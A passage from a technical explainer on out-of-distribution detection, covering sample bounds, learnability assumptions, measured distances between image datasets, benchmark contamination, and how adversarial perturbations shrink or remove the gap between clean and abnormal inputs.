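If the data lie in the unit square, τ = 0.1, and distance is the larger of the two coordinate differences, then 100 squares of side 0.1, each exactly τ across, cover the data. For an expected false-alarm rate of 1%, the formula gives 100 / (2.718 × 0.01), or about 3,700 samples. This rate is an average over possible training sets, and an unlucky set can produce a higher one. By Markov's inequality, 20 times as many samples, about 74,000, bring the rate to 1% or less with 95% confidence.

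In ten dimensions, the same τ gives 10¹⁰ cells, and the formula gives about 3.7 × 10¹¹ samples. Almost all of these are necessary in the worst case. A grid with ten points along each axis, spaced 1/9 apart, has 10¹⁰ points, and no two of them are within 0.1 of each other. If the clean data sit on such a grid, a sample at one point does not cover any other. Data spread evenly over the cube require fewer samples, because each ball is twice as wide as a cell and covers parts of many neighbouring cells, but the learner still needs something like a hundred million.

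To be cautious, the builder can assume a value of τ smaller than the true minimum distance, but halving it multiplies the number of cells by four in the square and by about a thousand in ten dimensions. Overestimating τ is worse, because the detector may then accept OOD inputs, and the builder cannot discover the mistake from clean data alone.

For pictures with 3,072 colour values, a τ of eight brightness levels gives more than 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ cells, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures. A bound of this kind is not useful if pictures can be anywhere in the space of colour values. But *N* counts only the cells needed to cover the clean data, which may occupy a small part of that space. Suppose a fixed camera photographs one object, and only the object's angle and the lamp's brightness vary. Two numbers then determine each picture, so the pictures lie on a two-dimensional surface, however many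 pixels they have.

In the simplest case, the clean data lie on a flat unit square inside the ten-dimensional cube, with the other eight coordinates fixed. One hundred cells cover them again, and 3,700 samples are enough. Learning the detector doesn't require knowing the surface, because the cells are used only in the analysis and the balls are placed at the samples. A little noise increases the number of samples needed only moderately. If it moves each of the ten coordinates by up to 0.01, grouping the points by squares of side 0.08 on the underlying surface keeps each group within 0.1 across, which takes 169 groups, or about 6,200 samples. In general, the number of cells grows roughly as (1/τ) to the power of the surface's dimension, with a larger constant for a larger or more strongly curved surface.

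### Smooth densities and convex supports

Several assumptions other than a known distance also work. Garov and Chaudhuri see the same procedure behind most of them, which accepts an input only if no OOD distribution still consistent with the clean samples could produce it. Such a detector never misses an OOD input, so the question for each assumption is whether the false alarm rate approaches zero as the number of clean samples grows. The table gives their results for the assumptions they study.

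| Assumption | Sample size may depend on the distributions (non-uniform) | One sample size for all (uniform) |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports only | Not learnable | Not learnable |
| Distance greater than a known τ | Learnable | Learnable if the clean support has a known maximum diameter |
| Disjoint supports; clean or OOD density with known smoothness | Learnable | Learnable if the clean support has a known maximum diameter |
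| Disjoint supports; convex clean support | Not learnable in two or more dimensions | Not learnable in two or more dimensions |
| Disjoint supports; convex clean support; clean distribution has a density | Learnable | Not learnable in two or more dimensions, even with a known maximum diameter |

Smoothness here means Hölder continuity, which requires that a density change by at most *C* × *r*^γ over a distance *r*, for known constants *C* and γ. A smooth OOD density has to be zero on the clean support and can rise only gradually outside it. Suppose clean data lie in [0, 1] and the OOD density changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. A detector that accepts everything within 0.01 of a sample then accepts only points where the OOD density is at most 0.01. These points span a length of at most 1.02, so the miss rate is about 1% at worst. No minimum distance between clean and OOD data is necessary,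 because little OOD data can lie close to the clean region.

If the clean density is the smooth one, it must fall gradually to zero toward the OOD support. The learner then divides the space into small cells and accepts only those with enough samples. The accepted cells are too far from the OOD support to contain OOD data, and the rejected cells hold little clean probability. In both cases the builder has to know *C* and γ beforehand. Garov and Chaudhuri note that their impossibility proof also works for distributions with densities, so the existence of a density is not enough.

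A region is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. When the clean support is convex, everything between clean samples is also clean, so the learner can accept their convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them. For numbers on a line, this is the interval from the smallest sample to the largest. A new clean input falls outside it only if it is the smallest or largest of all *n* + 1 values, which happens with probability at most 2/(*n* + 1). So 199 samples are enough for an expected false-alarm rate of at most 1%, and the learner doesn't need to know τ.

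This fails in two dimensions. Suppose nearly all the clean probability is spread along the edge of a disc, with a little inside. The convex hull of any finite sample is a polygon that touches the circle only at its corners, so nearly every new clean input falls outside it. Requiring the clean distribution to have a density fixes this, because the edge of a convex region then has probability zero. Even then, no sample size works for every distribution. The clean probability could lie in tiny patches around the corners of a polygon with far more corners than the learner has samples, and the hull would leave out most of the patches.

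Convexity is implausible for raw images, because the average of two photographs is a double exposure, which few systems would classify as clean. It may be more plausible for other measurements, such as the temperature and pressure readings of a machine in normal operation.

### Finite input spaces and short lists of clean distributions

Fang and colleagues also have positive results. The first is that detection can be learnable when the input space is finite and the supports are disjoint. For a single clean class, they assume that one available detector accepts everything and that, for every input, some available detector flags it. Detection is then learnable if and only if the available detectors include every possible detector, except perhaps the one that flags everything. They take this to mean that detection needs high-capacity models. For fully connected neural networks, some architecture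 makes detection learnable if and only if the input space is finite, and larger architectures of the same kind then work too.

Stored images satisfy the finiteness condition, since there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible pictures of CIFAR size. But without further assumptions, the only safe detector is one that accepts exactly the pictures in the training set. The earlier formula also applies to this detector, with *N* as the number of possible clean pictures. Image data is therefore learnable in this sense, but the result has little practical use because the training set would have to contain nearly all the clean pictures likely to occur.

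Another result assumes a finite list of possible clean distributions, which Fang and colleagues justify by the finite number of datasets that researchers have. With bounded inputs, detection is then learnable if and only if a compatibility condition holds. For each clean distribution on the list, one detector has to come arbitrarily close to both minimum error rates against every OOD distribution that may accompany it. When the condition holds, the excess error can shrink almost as fast as 1/√*n*, because the learner only needs the samples to identify which distribution on the list produced them and can rely on prior knowledge for the rest. This is a strong assumption for someone whose data come from a new camera or hospital that is not on the list.

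Their third result assumes that an even mixture of clean and OOD data has a density between 1/*b* and *b* throughout a region of finite size, for some fixed *b*. Detection is then learnable if the class of detectors contains an error-free one for each pair of clean and OOD distributions and has a finite Natarajan dimension, a measure of complexity that extends the VC dimension to more than two classes. The upper limit on density rules out the construction used in the impossibility proof. An unnoticed hole of size *v* in the clean data can contain at most a share 2*bv* of the OOD inputs, so a detector that overlooks a small hole misses few of them.

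### Learning from positive examples

In positive-only learning, an algorithm receives examples from inside an unknown region but none from outside, and has to classify both kinds. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) note in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* that OOD detection with a single clean class fits this description. In this setting, the builder knows that the clean region belongs to a particular family, such as all intervals or all half-planes, and OOD inputs can lie anywhere outside that region.

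The safe choice is again to accept only points that lie in every candidate region containing the samples. By an old result that they restate, some algorithm can learn the family with a fixed sample size if and only if the family of all finite intersections of its regions has finite VC dimension. Boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition, since two overlapping boxes intersect in a box. The learner accepts the smallest box around the *n* samples. In *d* dimensions, a new clean input falls outside this box with probability at most 2*d*/(*n* + 1), because it would have to be more extreme than every sample in at least one of 2*d* directions. In ten dimensions, 1,999 samples give an expected false-alarm rate of 1% or less, whereas the distance condition alone required 3.7 × 10¹¹ samples. Knowing the shape of the clean region can therefore reduce the number of samples needed far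 more than knowing the width of the gap around it.

Half-planes cannot be learned from clean data alone, although their VC dimension is only 3, because their intersections include polygons with any number of corners. If the clean data are many points on a circle, a straight line can cut off any one of them, so each point that has not yet appeared might be the OOD one. For this reason, *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025) describes the worst-case results as largely negative, with almost no interesting families being learnable.

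They also give the algorithm unlabelled samples from a reference distribution, which need not match the incoming stream but must cover all of it. In the simplest version, the reference distribution gives every set of inputs at least a fixed fraction σ of the probability that the stream gives it. Every family with finite VC dimension then becomes learnable, and the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the VC dimension and, apart from logarithmic factors, to 1/(error × σ)². In the impossibility proof above, all OOD inputs equal one number *y*. If they make up 10% of the stream and σ is one half, each reference sample has at least a 5% chance of being *y*, so *y* appears in the data. An operator with a log of unlabelled inputs may be able to use this method, but it won't help detect kinds of OOD input that first appear after the log ends.

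Builders often want the detector to belong to the chosen family, such as networks of a given design. Learners that obey this restriction are called proper. The safe region is often not a member of the family, as when half-planes intersect in a polygon, and a proper learner must then accept some inputs without evidence. Ben-David and colleagues show that a proper learner can succeed if and only if the family has finite VC dimension and meets a second condition. For any set of clean samples, there must be a list of regions from the family, each containing all the samples, such that every input outside the safe region belongs to only a small fraction of the regions. The length of the list may depend on that fraction but not on the samples. The learner picks one region from the list at random, so any particular OOD input is unlikely to be accepted.

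For some families, this random choice is necessary because no deterministic proper learner works. For some families of VC dimension 1, a proper learner's error tends to zero on every problem, but no sample size guarantees a given accuracy, even if it is chosen to suit the true region. The detector with a shrinking radius had much the same defect.

*Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, November 2026) proved that the standard axioms of mathematics do not always settle whether a deterministic proper learner exists. Its example is a family of VC dimension 2 that a randomised learner can provably learn. The undecidable cases need input spaces far larger than the set of whole numbers. On every countable space, which includes anything a computer can store, three conditions on the family determine whether a deterministic proper learner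 exists.

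## Checking whether real data has a gap

A builder who wants to rely on a minimum distance τ between clean and OOD data needs a value for τ, and the obvious approach is to estimate it from data. This requires a sample of OOD inputs to represent those that will arrive in use, so every result depends on how well that sample was chosen.

### Measuring the distances

The builder first chooses how to measure distance. For pictures, a common choice is the largest difference in any single colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, because perturbation budgets usually use the same measure. All pictures also need the same size and processing. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a standard benchmark for OOD detectors, left out two older test sets because obvious artefacts in their pictures made detection trivial. A builder who used such pictures would measure a gap created by the artefacts.

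The builder next splits the clean data into a reference set and a held-out set. For each held-out clean picture, the builder finds the distance to its nearest neighbour in the reference set, then does the same for each OOD picture. Both searches must use the same reference set, since nearest-neighbour distances shrink as the set grows.

This gives two lists of distances. The smallest OOD distance shows how close the OOD data come to known clean data, and the 1% and 5% quantiles show whether one odd picture or many come that close. If the low quantiles are about the same in both lists, distance doesn't separate the two sources. The union-of-balls detector needs a radius larger than nearly all the clean distances and smaller than all the OOD ones. If 95% of the clean distances are below 0.10 and the smallest OOD distance is 0.25, a radius of 0.15 meets both conditions. The closest pairs are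 also worth checking by eye, because they may be duplicates or labelling errors.

### What a finite sample can show

Every clean sample lies in the clean support and every OOD sample lies in the OOD support, so the distance between the supports is at most the smallest distance between a clean sample and an OOD sample. One such pair 0.02 apart refutes the claim that the gap is 0.05. If the same stored picture appears in both samples, and neither copy is there by mistake, the distributions overlap.

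No sample can prove that a gap exists. If one OOD input in a million falls right beside the clean data, a sample of 10,000 OOD inputs has a 99% chance of containing no such input. A sample can only put an upper bound on how often these inputs occur. Suppose the builder chooses a radius in advance, draws 6,000 independent OOD inputs from one source, and finds none within that radius of the reference set. Then, with 95% confidence, at most about 0.05% of inputs from that source fall within the radius. The bound doesn't apply to other sources, or to parts of the clean support that the reference set fails to cover.

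Large distances are easy to misread when inputs have many dimensions. For example, if two CIFAR-size pictures have 3,072 values each, all independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that the pictures are within 0.9 of each other is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. Someone who draws 50,000 "clean" and 10,000 "OOD" pictures from this same distribution will almost certainly find a minimum distance above 0.9 between the two sets, and could mistake it for a gap. Checking the clean-to-clean distances would reveal the mistake, because they are just as large.

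### Distances between image classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) made measurements of this kind on four image datasets in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. They wanted to know whether a classifier could be both accurate and robust to attack, so they measured the distance from each image to its nearest neighbour with a different label. These are distances between classes of clean data, such as cats and dogs, not between clean and OOD data.

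| Collection | Usual perturbation budget | Smallest distance between classes, training to training | Smallest distance between classes, test to training | Same as previous column, with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.290 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.098 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.102 |
| Restricted ImageNet (nine broad classes) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.000 |

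With the true labels, every distance is at least three times the budget. For CIFAR-10, the closest training pictures from different classes are 54 brightness levels apart, compared with a budget of eight. But the researchers got the training figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet only after removing a few pictures. One SVHN picture appeared twice, labelled once as a one and once as a five, which would have made the minimum distance zero. Because a single labelling error can determine the minimum, it is a good idea to report quantiles too.

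Yang and colleagues point out that they measured distances between samples, not between the supports. Some pictures from different classes may be much closer together than the ones they measured, but too rare to appear in the test sets.

A distance above the budget is weak evidence of separate supports, because randomly labeled groups can also exceed it. In the experiment with random labels, the groups came from the same distribution, so there was no gap between them, yet the smallest test-to-training distance for CIFAR-10 was 0.098, about three times the budget. With the true labels, the distance was 0.220, so the classes are farther apart than random groups.

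A detector could hardly use these distances. With random labels, CIFAR-10 test pictures were on average 0.475 from the nearest training picture with a different label. About nine in ten training pictures have a different random label, so the nearest training picture of any label is about as far away. A union-of-balls detector with a radius of 0.2 would therefore flag a typical clean picture. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) measures distances within classes as well as between them, and calls data misaligned when a sample lies closer to another class than to its own.

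### Which test pictures are really OOD

Measuring clean-to-OOD distances also requires OOD pictures that show none of the in-distribution classes. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) checked 400 random pictures from each of the test sets that researchers commonly use with ImageNet-1K, the version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes. Objects from those classes appeared in 59.5% of the pictures from Places, 57.0% from Species, 20.2% from ImageNet-O and 2.5% from a set of iNaturalist plants. Some classes coincide, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. In other cases the object is there by chance, like the zebras among the striped pictures in a collection of textures.

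Garov and Chaudhuri give ImageNet and ImageNet-O as an example of a benchmark with geometric separation. The separation is doubtful if "clean" means any picture of an ImageNet object, because a fifth of ImageNet-O then counts as clean. The supports might still be disjoint if "clean" means only the kind of picture ImageNet's collectors gathered.

Contamination also makes detectors look worse than they are. On Species, more than 85% of the pictures counted as wrongly accepted by one strong detector actually contained an ImageNet object. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore built NINCO, a set of 5,879 pictures that they checked one by one.

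Conversely, clean datasets can contain OOD pictures. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) re-examined 2,597 pictures that an earlier review had left without a class, out of the 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set. They found that 655 showed something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb (a freshwater fish) labelled "electric ray". Before measuring anything, the builder has to decide whether to treat such pictures as clean because of their origin or as OOD because of their content, since leaving them in the reference set can make OOD inputs look closer to clean data than they are.

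### Near-OOD and far-OOD scores

Detector scores provide indirect evidence of separation. Benchmarks divide OOD test sets into near-OOD and far-OOD. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines near-OOD sets as those that differ from the clean data only in their classes, and far-OOD sets as those that also differ obviously in style or domain. If CIFAR-10 is the clean data, CIFAR-100 is near-OOD and MNIST is far-OOD. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.918 on CIFAR-100 and 1.000 on MNIST for a detector that compares pictures with text labels.

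ImageNet-1K's classes are too varied to separate near-OOD from far-OOD test sets clearly by meaning, so Zhang and colleagues grouped the sets by how well existing detectors did on them. Near-OOD scores on ImageNet are therefore lower partly by definition. In *Don't Replace, Complement*, Shin and Kim (2026) tested 18 detectors on this benchmark. With a standard vision transformer, the Mahalanobis++ detector, which measures how far an input's features lie from those of each class, had an AUROC of 0.799 on near-OOD data and 0.933 on far-OOD data. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it missed 66% of the near-OOD pictures and 25% of the far-OOD ones. When Shin and Kim added their method to the detector, the near-OOD AUROC rose to 0.811 but the far-OOD AUROC fell to 0.923.

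Larger models do much better. The scores below come from Rozumnyi and colleagues, who used a strong classifier, EVA02-L, and took the best of 21 detectors for each test set. A builder who doesn't know the OOD data can't choose a detector this way, so the scores are somewhat optimistic. The contamination shares come from Bitterwolf and colleagues.

| OOD test set | Group | Share showing ImageNet-1K objects | Best AUROC | Lowest miss rate at 5% false alarms |
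|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | Far | 2.5% | 0.998 | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Far | 4.9% | 0.988 | 5.8% |
| Textures | Far | 25.6% | 0.941 | 21.2% |
| NINCO | Near | Removed by hand | 0.967 | 16.9% |
| SSB-hard | Near | 41.6% | 0.927 | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | Not in the benchmark | Removed by hand | 0.842 | 65.0% |

NINCO now scores better than Textures, although it belongs to the near group.

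These numbers put a lower limit on total variation distance (TV), since power minus the false-alarm rate cannot exceed it. For NINCO, the power is 83.1% and the false-alarm rate is 5%, so the TV between the two sources is at least about 0.78. For the iNaturalist plants, it is at least about 0.94. The limits also hold for the raw pictures, because the detector computes its score from them. Poor detector performance does not put an upper limit on TV, since a better detector may exist. Even a TV of 1 would not show how wide any gap is.

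In SSB-hard, 41.6% of the pictures contain ImageNet objects. If a detector scored these the same way as clean pictures, its AUROC could not exceed 0.584 + 0.416 × ½, or about 0.79. The actual AUROC is 0.927, so the detector must be distinguishing many of them from clean pictures. The model, EVA02-L, had also trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which SSB-hard comes, and had probably learned many of the supposedly unknown classes. The result is therefore poor evidence about inputs that are new to the model.

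### Pixels and features

Most of these detectors work with a network's features, the numbers it computes from a picture before assigning a class. Distances between features can differ greatly from distances between pixels. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) notes that two pictures with similar pixels often don't show the same kind of object. A network trained to recognise objects may compute similar features for two photographs of cats and very different features for a photograph of a lorry, even if the lorry's colours match those of one of the cats.

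Features can also destroy a gap. Suppose each input has two coordinates. The first is uniform between 0 and 1 for all inputs, and the second is 0 for clean inputs and 5 for OOD inputs. The gap is 5, but if a network keeps only the first coordinate, clean and OOD features have the same distribution. Something similar happened when the network trained on aeroplanes, cats and lorries failed to separate dogs from its training data. Features can't create a gap between distributions that overlap, because identical inputs have identical features.

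The choice of layer also matters. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring*, a detector for CIFAR-100 that used only the network's last features had an AUROC of 0.835 on far-OOD data and 0.796 on near-OOD data. Adding features from three earlier layers raised the far-OOD figure to 0.900 but lowered the near-OOD figure to 0.771. Early layers respond to edges and textures, which near-OOD images share with clean ones. A builder should therefore repeat the nearest-neighbour measurement on the features the detector will use.

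Training a simple classifier on examples from two sources can test whether features separate them. Li and colleagues did this with ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD, a near-OOD set. Even for the largest model they tried, the AUROC stayed below 0.95. They call the remaining error irreducible, but their classifier was linear, so a more flexible one might have found a separation that it missed.

A good result on this test can mislead too. Lee and Kang (2026, *Dataset identity, not novelty*) fitted linear classifiers to features of ImageNet and several OOD datasets. The average AUROC was 0.989 on new pictures from an OOD dataset used in the fitting, but 0.917 on a dataset left out. With CIFAR-100 as the clean data, the average fell from 0.945 to 0.747, below the 0.808 from a score that used no OOD data. The classifiers had mostly learned to recognise particular datasets, so a builder should hold out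 a whole OOD dataset and not just some of its pictures.

Features may also contain a separation that the detector fails to use. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested models that compare pictures with text labels, and gave them lists of things outside the 1,000 classes. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the models missed 58.6% of the Fi-ImageNet-1k pictures on average when a language model had written the list, and 13.8% when the list contained the correct names of the objects.

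Evidence from outside image classification is more limited. Li and colleagues tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At a 5% false-alarm rate, detectors based on the model's uncertainty missed more than 95% of inputs from one different text collection and more than 92% from another. Flagging 5% of inputs at random would miss 95%. Other methods may still tell the texts apart easily.

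A wide gap between features does not guarantee a wide gap between inputs. Suppose clean inputs lie between 0 and 1 and OOD inputs lie between 1.01 and 2.01. Suppose also that a feature is 0 for inputs up to 1, rises linearly to 1 at 1.01, and stays at 1 after that. The feature gap is 1, but the input gap is only 0.01. In general, if changing an input by a distance *d* can move its features by up to *L* × *d*, a feature gap of *g* guarantees only that the input gap is at least *g*/*L*. In this example *L* is 100, and a clean input at 1 needs to move only 0.01 to reach the OOD range.

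## What an attacker does to the gap

So far the abnormal inputs have come from a fixed source, but an attacker can also change inputs within a perturbation budget ε. One option is to alter an OOD input, such as a picture the system ought to refuse, until the detector accepts it. Such changes narrow the gap by a known amount. The attacker can also alter a clean input until the classifier gets it wrong, and in that case there is no gap that a designer can count on.

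### Moving OOD inputs towards the clean data

Suppose the clean and OOD supports are a distance τ apart. An attacker with budget ε can bring an OOD input to within τ − ε of the clean support. If τ is larger than ε, a gap remains, and a detector that accepts only unaltered clean inputs can still make no errors.

Many designers also want the detector to accept clean inputs that have changed slightly. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) defines a slightly perturbed clean input as in-distribution, even if the change fools the classifier. The detector must then accept everything within ε of the clean support and reject everything within ε of the OOD support. These regions stay apart only if τ is larger than 2ε. With a budget of eight brightness levels, the supports must be more than 16 levels apart. The one-level gap that separable image files always have is too small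 even for a budget of one level.

The union-of-balls detector of Garov and Chaudhuri needs more training samples when an attacker can perturb its inputs. If every clean input lies within a distance *s* of some training sample, the balls need a radius of at least *s* + ε to accept perturbed clean inputs, and below τ − ε to reject perturbed OOD inputs. Both are possible only if *s* is less than τ − 2ε. If τ is 20 levels and ε is 8, *s* must be below 4 levels instead of below 20, so the cells that cover the clean data must be about a fifth as wide. For data that fill ten dimensions, this multiplies the number of cells by about ten million.

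Practical detectors fail long before an attacker has closed such a gap. In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, Fort (2022) used small pixel changes to make detectors accept OOD pictures and reject clean ones. The attacks worked with CIFAR-100 as clean data and either CIFAR-10 or the house numbers of SVHN as OOD data. They also worked on a detector built on CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text. A slightly altered house number still looks like a house number, so the attack probably didn't move the picture near the clean support. It more likely exploited features that change a lot when the pixels change slightly.

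### Starting from a clean input

An adversarial input is by definition a clean input changed by at most ε, so it lies within ε of the clean support. The definition sets no minimum distance, because the attacker can make the change as small as the attack allows. A detector's builder therefore has no basis for assuming a value of τ.

If the attacker alters a clean input at distance *s* from the nearest training sample, the union-of-balls detector always accepts the result when *s* + ε is at most τ. For an altered training sample, *s* is zero, so ε need only be at most τ. More training data reduce *s*, so the detector accepts more attacks as it gets better on clean inputs. The builder could shrink τ below ε, but this causes more false alarms, and the attacker may be able to respond with a smaller change.

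The classifier sets a minimum size for that change, because the altered picture has to cross the decision boundary, where the classifier's output switches from one class to another. If the classifier is right everywhere within a distance *r* of a clean picture, the attacker must move that picture by more than *r*. But this distance is measured from the starting picture, not from the clean support, so the altered picture may be very close to another clean picture, or identical to it.

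Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the distance from 100 CIFAR-10 test images to the decision boundary. They found the closest boundary point, then repeated the search in dozens of directions, each at right angles to the earlier ones. The distance grew slowly and smoothly, and the boundary usually stayed close in random directions between those they had found. With an ordinary network, the changes needed to reach the boundary were too small for a person to notice until beyond the 50th direction. An attacker therefore has many small changes to choose from, and a detector that blocks one direction leaves many others open. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images, moved the boundary further away.

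### Inside the clean support or beside it

Error-free detection of attacks is possible in principle only if adversarial inputs fall outside the clean support, which depends on the shape of that support. If clean data fill a region, as a machine's temperature and pressure readings might, a small step from most clean points leads to another possible clean point. Most small steps lead off the support if clean data lie on a thin surface instead.

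Photographs seem closer to the thin surface. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimates that natural pictures within a CIFAR-10 class vary in only about 20 independent ways, although each picture has 3,072 colour values. The method tends to underestimate this number, but if 20 is right, less than 1% of the squared length of a step in a random direction lies along the surface. A detector with an exact description of the surface could flag any picture off it, however short the step, just as one reddish pixel distinguishes a picture from a collection of grey ones.

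The gap between clean and adversarial inputs has no guaranteed minimum size. Suppose clean inputs are points on a line segment, with a second coordinate of exactly 0, and the attacker changes that coordinate to 0.001. A rule that flags any nonzero value makes no errors, but the attacker can use 0.0001 instead, and eventually the change is smaller than the measurement error. The detector's builder also has only samples from the surface that clean data lie on. Judging by the distances that Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured, the distance from a typical CIFAR-10 test picture to the nearest training picture is about 15 times the usual attack budget, so an attack would hardly change nearest-neighbour distances between raw pictures.

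Sensor noise blurs the distinction between a surface and a filled region. Gaussian noise on every pixel spreads the clean support over the whole space and rules out error-free detection, but clean and attacked pictures can still be almost perfectly separable. Suppose a camera photographs one fixed scene and adds independent noise with a standard deviation σ of 10 levels to each of 3,072 values, while an attacker shifts every value by one level in a fixed pattern of ups and downs. The shift has a Euclidean length *L* of √3072, or about 55 levels, and

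TV = 2Φ(*L* / 2σ) − 1 ≈ 0.994,

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. No single pixel reveals anything, but the evidence from all of them adds up. To use it, a detector would have to know both the scene and the pattern.

### Evidence that attacks leave the surface

In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) trained a generative model, which assigns a probability to any picture, on clean CIFAR-10 images. They then attacked a separate classifier, changing each pixel value by at most eight levels. The adversarial pictures typically had probabilities several orders of magnitude lower than clean ones. To detect attacks, they ranked each new picture's probability among those of the training pictures. This worked best against attacks that make larger changes, but it also detected attacks designed to change as little as possible.

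These results show that the attacks moved pictures to less probable places, but not that the pictures left the support. Random noise also lowered the likelihood while reducing the classifier's accuracy far less, so the score responds to small disturbances in general. The attacks were also not adaptive, meaning they were not designed to keep the likelihood high. Song and colleagues used the same generative model for a defence that shifts each picture towards a more probable one before classifying it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) cut that defence's accuracy from a reported 46% to 9% with an attack designed for it. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) also describes ordinary attacks as drifting off the data surface, but presents a way to steer them back towards it within the same budget.

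*USAD* also relies on displacement, which it measures in a classifier's features. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 1/255, a simple one-step attack changed the spread of the features by 0.140, and a test based on spread flagged 79% of batches of 50 attacked pictures. AutoAttack, a combination of several strong attacks, changed the spread by only 0.046, and the test flagged 26% of its batches. A strong attack can therefore displace the features less than a simple one. A change in spread also shows only that the attacked pictures differ as a group. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* tested OOD detectors on single pictures attacked with the same budget, and the detectors flagged few of the pictures at a 5% false-alarm rate.

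Salvatore and colleagues argue indirectly that the nearest errors are off the surface. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the resulting pictures varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions and looked like noise to a person. A region with that many dimensions comes close to almost any picture, and nearly all the pictures in it are ones a camera would never produce.

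The mathematical model only partly explains this. It treats the region as a randomly placed ellipsoid, and the expected squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid gains dimensions. That is still far more than the squared distance of about 3 that a budget of 8/255 allows. The experiments support the trend, since across 18 networks the more robust ones had regions of lower dimension. The regions of the most robust networks still had about 250 dimensions, compared with about 10 for natural pictures on the same measure.

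### Evidence that errors also lie on the surface

The clearest evidence on the other side comes from artificial data whose support is known exactly. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues trained networks to tell apart points on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. One network made no errors on 20 million random test points. The researchers then searched for errors, rescaling the point after every step to keep it on its sphere, and found them at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. These adversarial inputs all lie in the clean support and have the same clean density as any other point on their sphere, so a detector with a perfect model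 of the surface would accept them all.

They also proved that such errors must be close by if the classifier gets an appreciable share of points wrong. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that it gets wrong. The errors are as far as possible from the other points when they form a single cap around one pole. In *n* dimensions, the height of a random point above the equator is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1/√*n*, so a cap that holds a share μ begins at a height of about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√*n*, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Most points lie near the equator, so this height is roughly their distance from the nearest error. With 5% errors and 500 dimensions, the average distance can't be much more than 0.07. Trained networks came close to this limit.

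It is unclear how far this applies to photographs. The *n* in the formula reflects the dimension of the surface that the data occupy. If that dimension is only about 20 for photographs, the same 5% of errors could be about 0.37 away on a sphere of radius 1, which is no longer small. Gilmer and colleagues found no errors with their attack in fewer than 100 dimensions. A simpler network with unlimited training data also learned to separate the spheres perfectly, which left no adversarial inputs on them.

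In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2019), Stutz, Hein and Schiele found both kinds of adversarial input in image data. Ordinary attacks produced images off the surface on which clean images lie, but attacks restricted to an approximation of that surface also succeeded. They regard the on-surface cases as ordinary generalisation errors, which an attacker can search for but a test set includes only by chance.

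Zhang and colleagues' claim that adversarial problems have no gap is therefore partly a theorem and partly an assumption. By definition, an adversarial input is at most ε from the clean support, and the definition does not rule out any smaller distance. The distance is zero if the classifier makes errors inside the clean support and the attacker can reach them. Almost every real classifier makes such errors, and the one that Song and colleagues attacked misclassified 8% of clean test pictures. But nobody has shown that most clean photographs have an error of this kind within the usual attack budget. If the nearest errors are mostly outside the clean support, today's attacks may well leave a gap, though its width is unknown and an attacker who adapts could place inputs inside it.

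### How much harm an undetectable attack can do

Even without a gap, a detector can be useful if the total variation distance (TV) between clean and attacked inputs is large. Zhang and colleagues connect TV to the harm that an attack does. Let *h*(*x*) be the classifier's answer and *f*(*x*) the true label, and let *E* be the set of inputs on which they differ. Attacks leave the true label unchanged in their set-up, so the same *E* applies before and after the attack. If *P* is the clean distribution and *Q* is now the distribution of attacked inputs, the classifier's error rate is *P*(*E*) on clean data and *Q*(*E*) under attack. No event can differ in probability by more than TV, so

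error under attack ≤ clean error + TV.

Theorem 1 of Zhang and colleagues has 2 × TV in place of TV. Their proof adds up the absolute difference between the two densities over the whole space, so it counts both the regions where attacked inputs are more common than clean ones and the regions where they are less common. Each group contributes TV, but only the first can raise the error. The factor of two matters in practice because their version is trivial once TV reaches one half.

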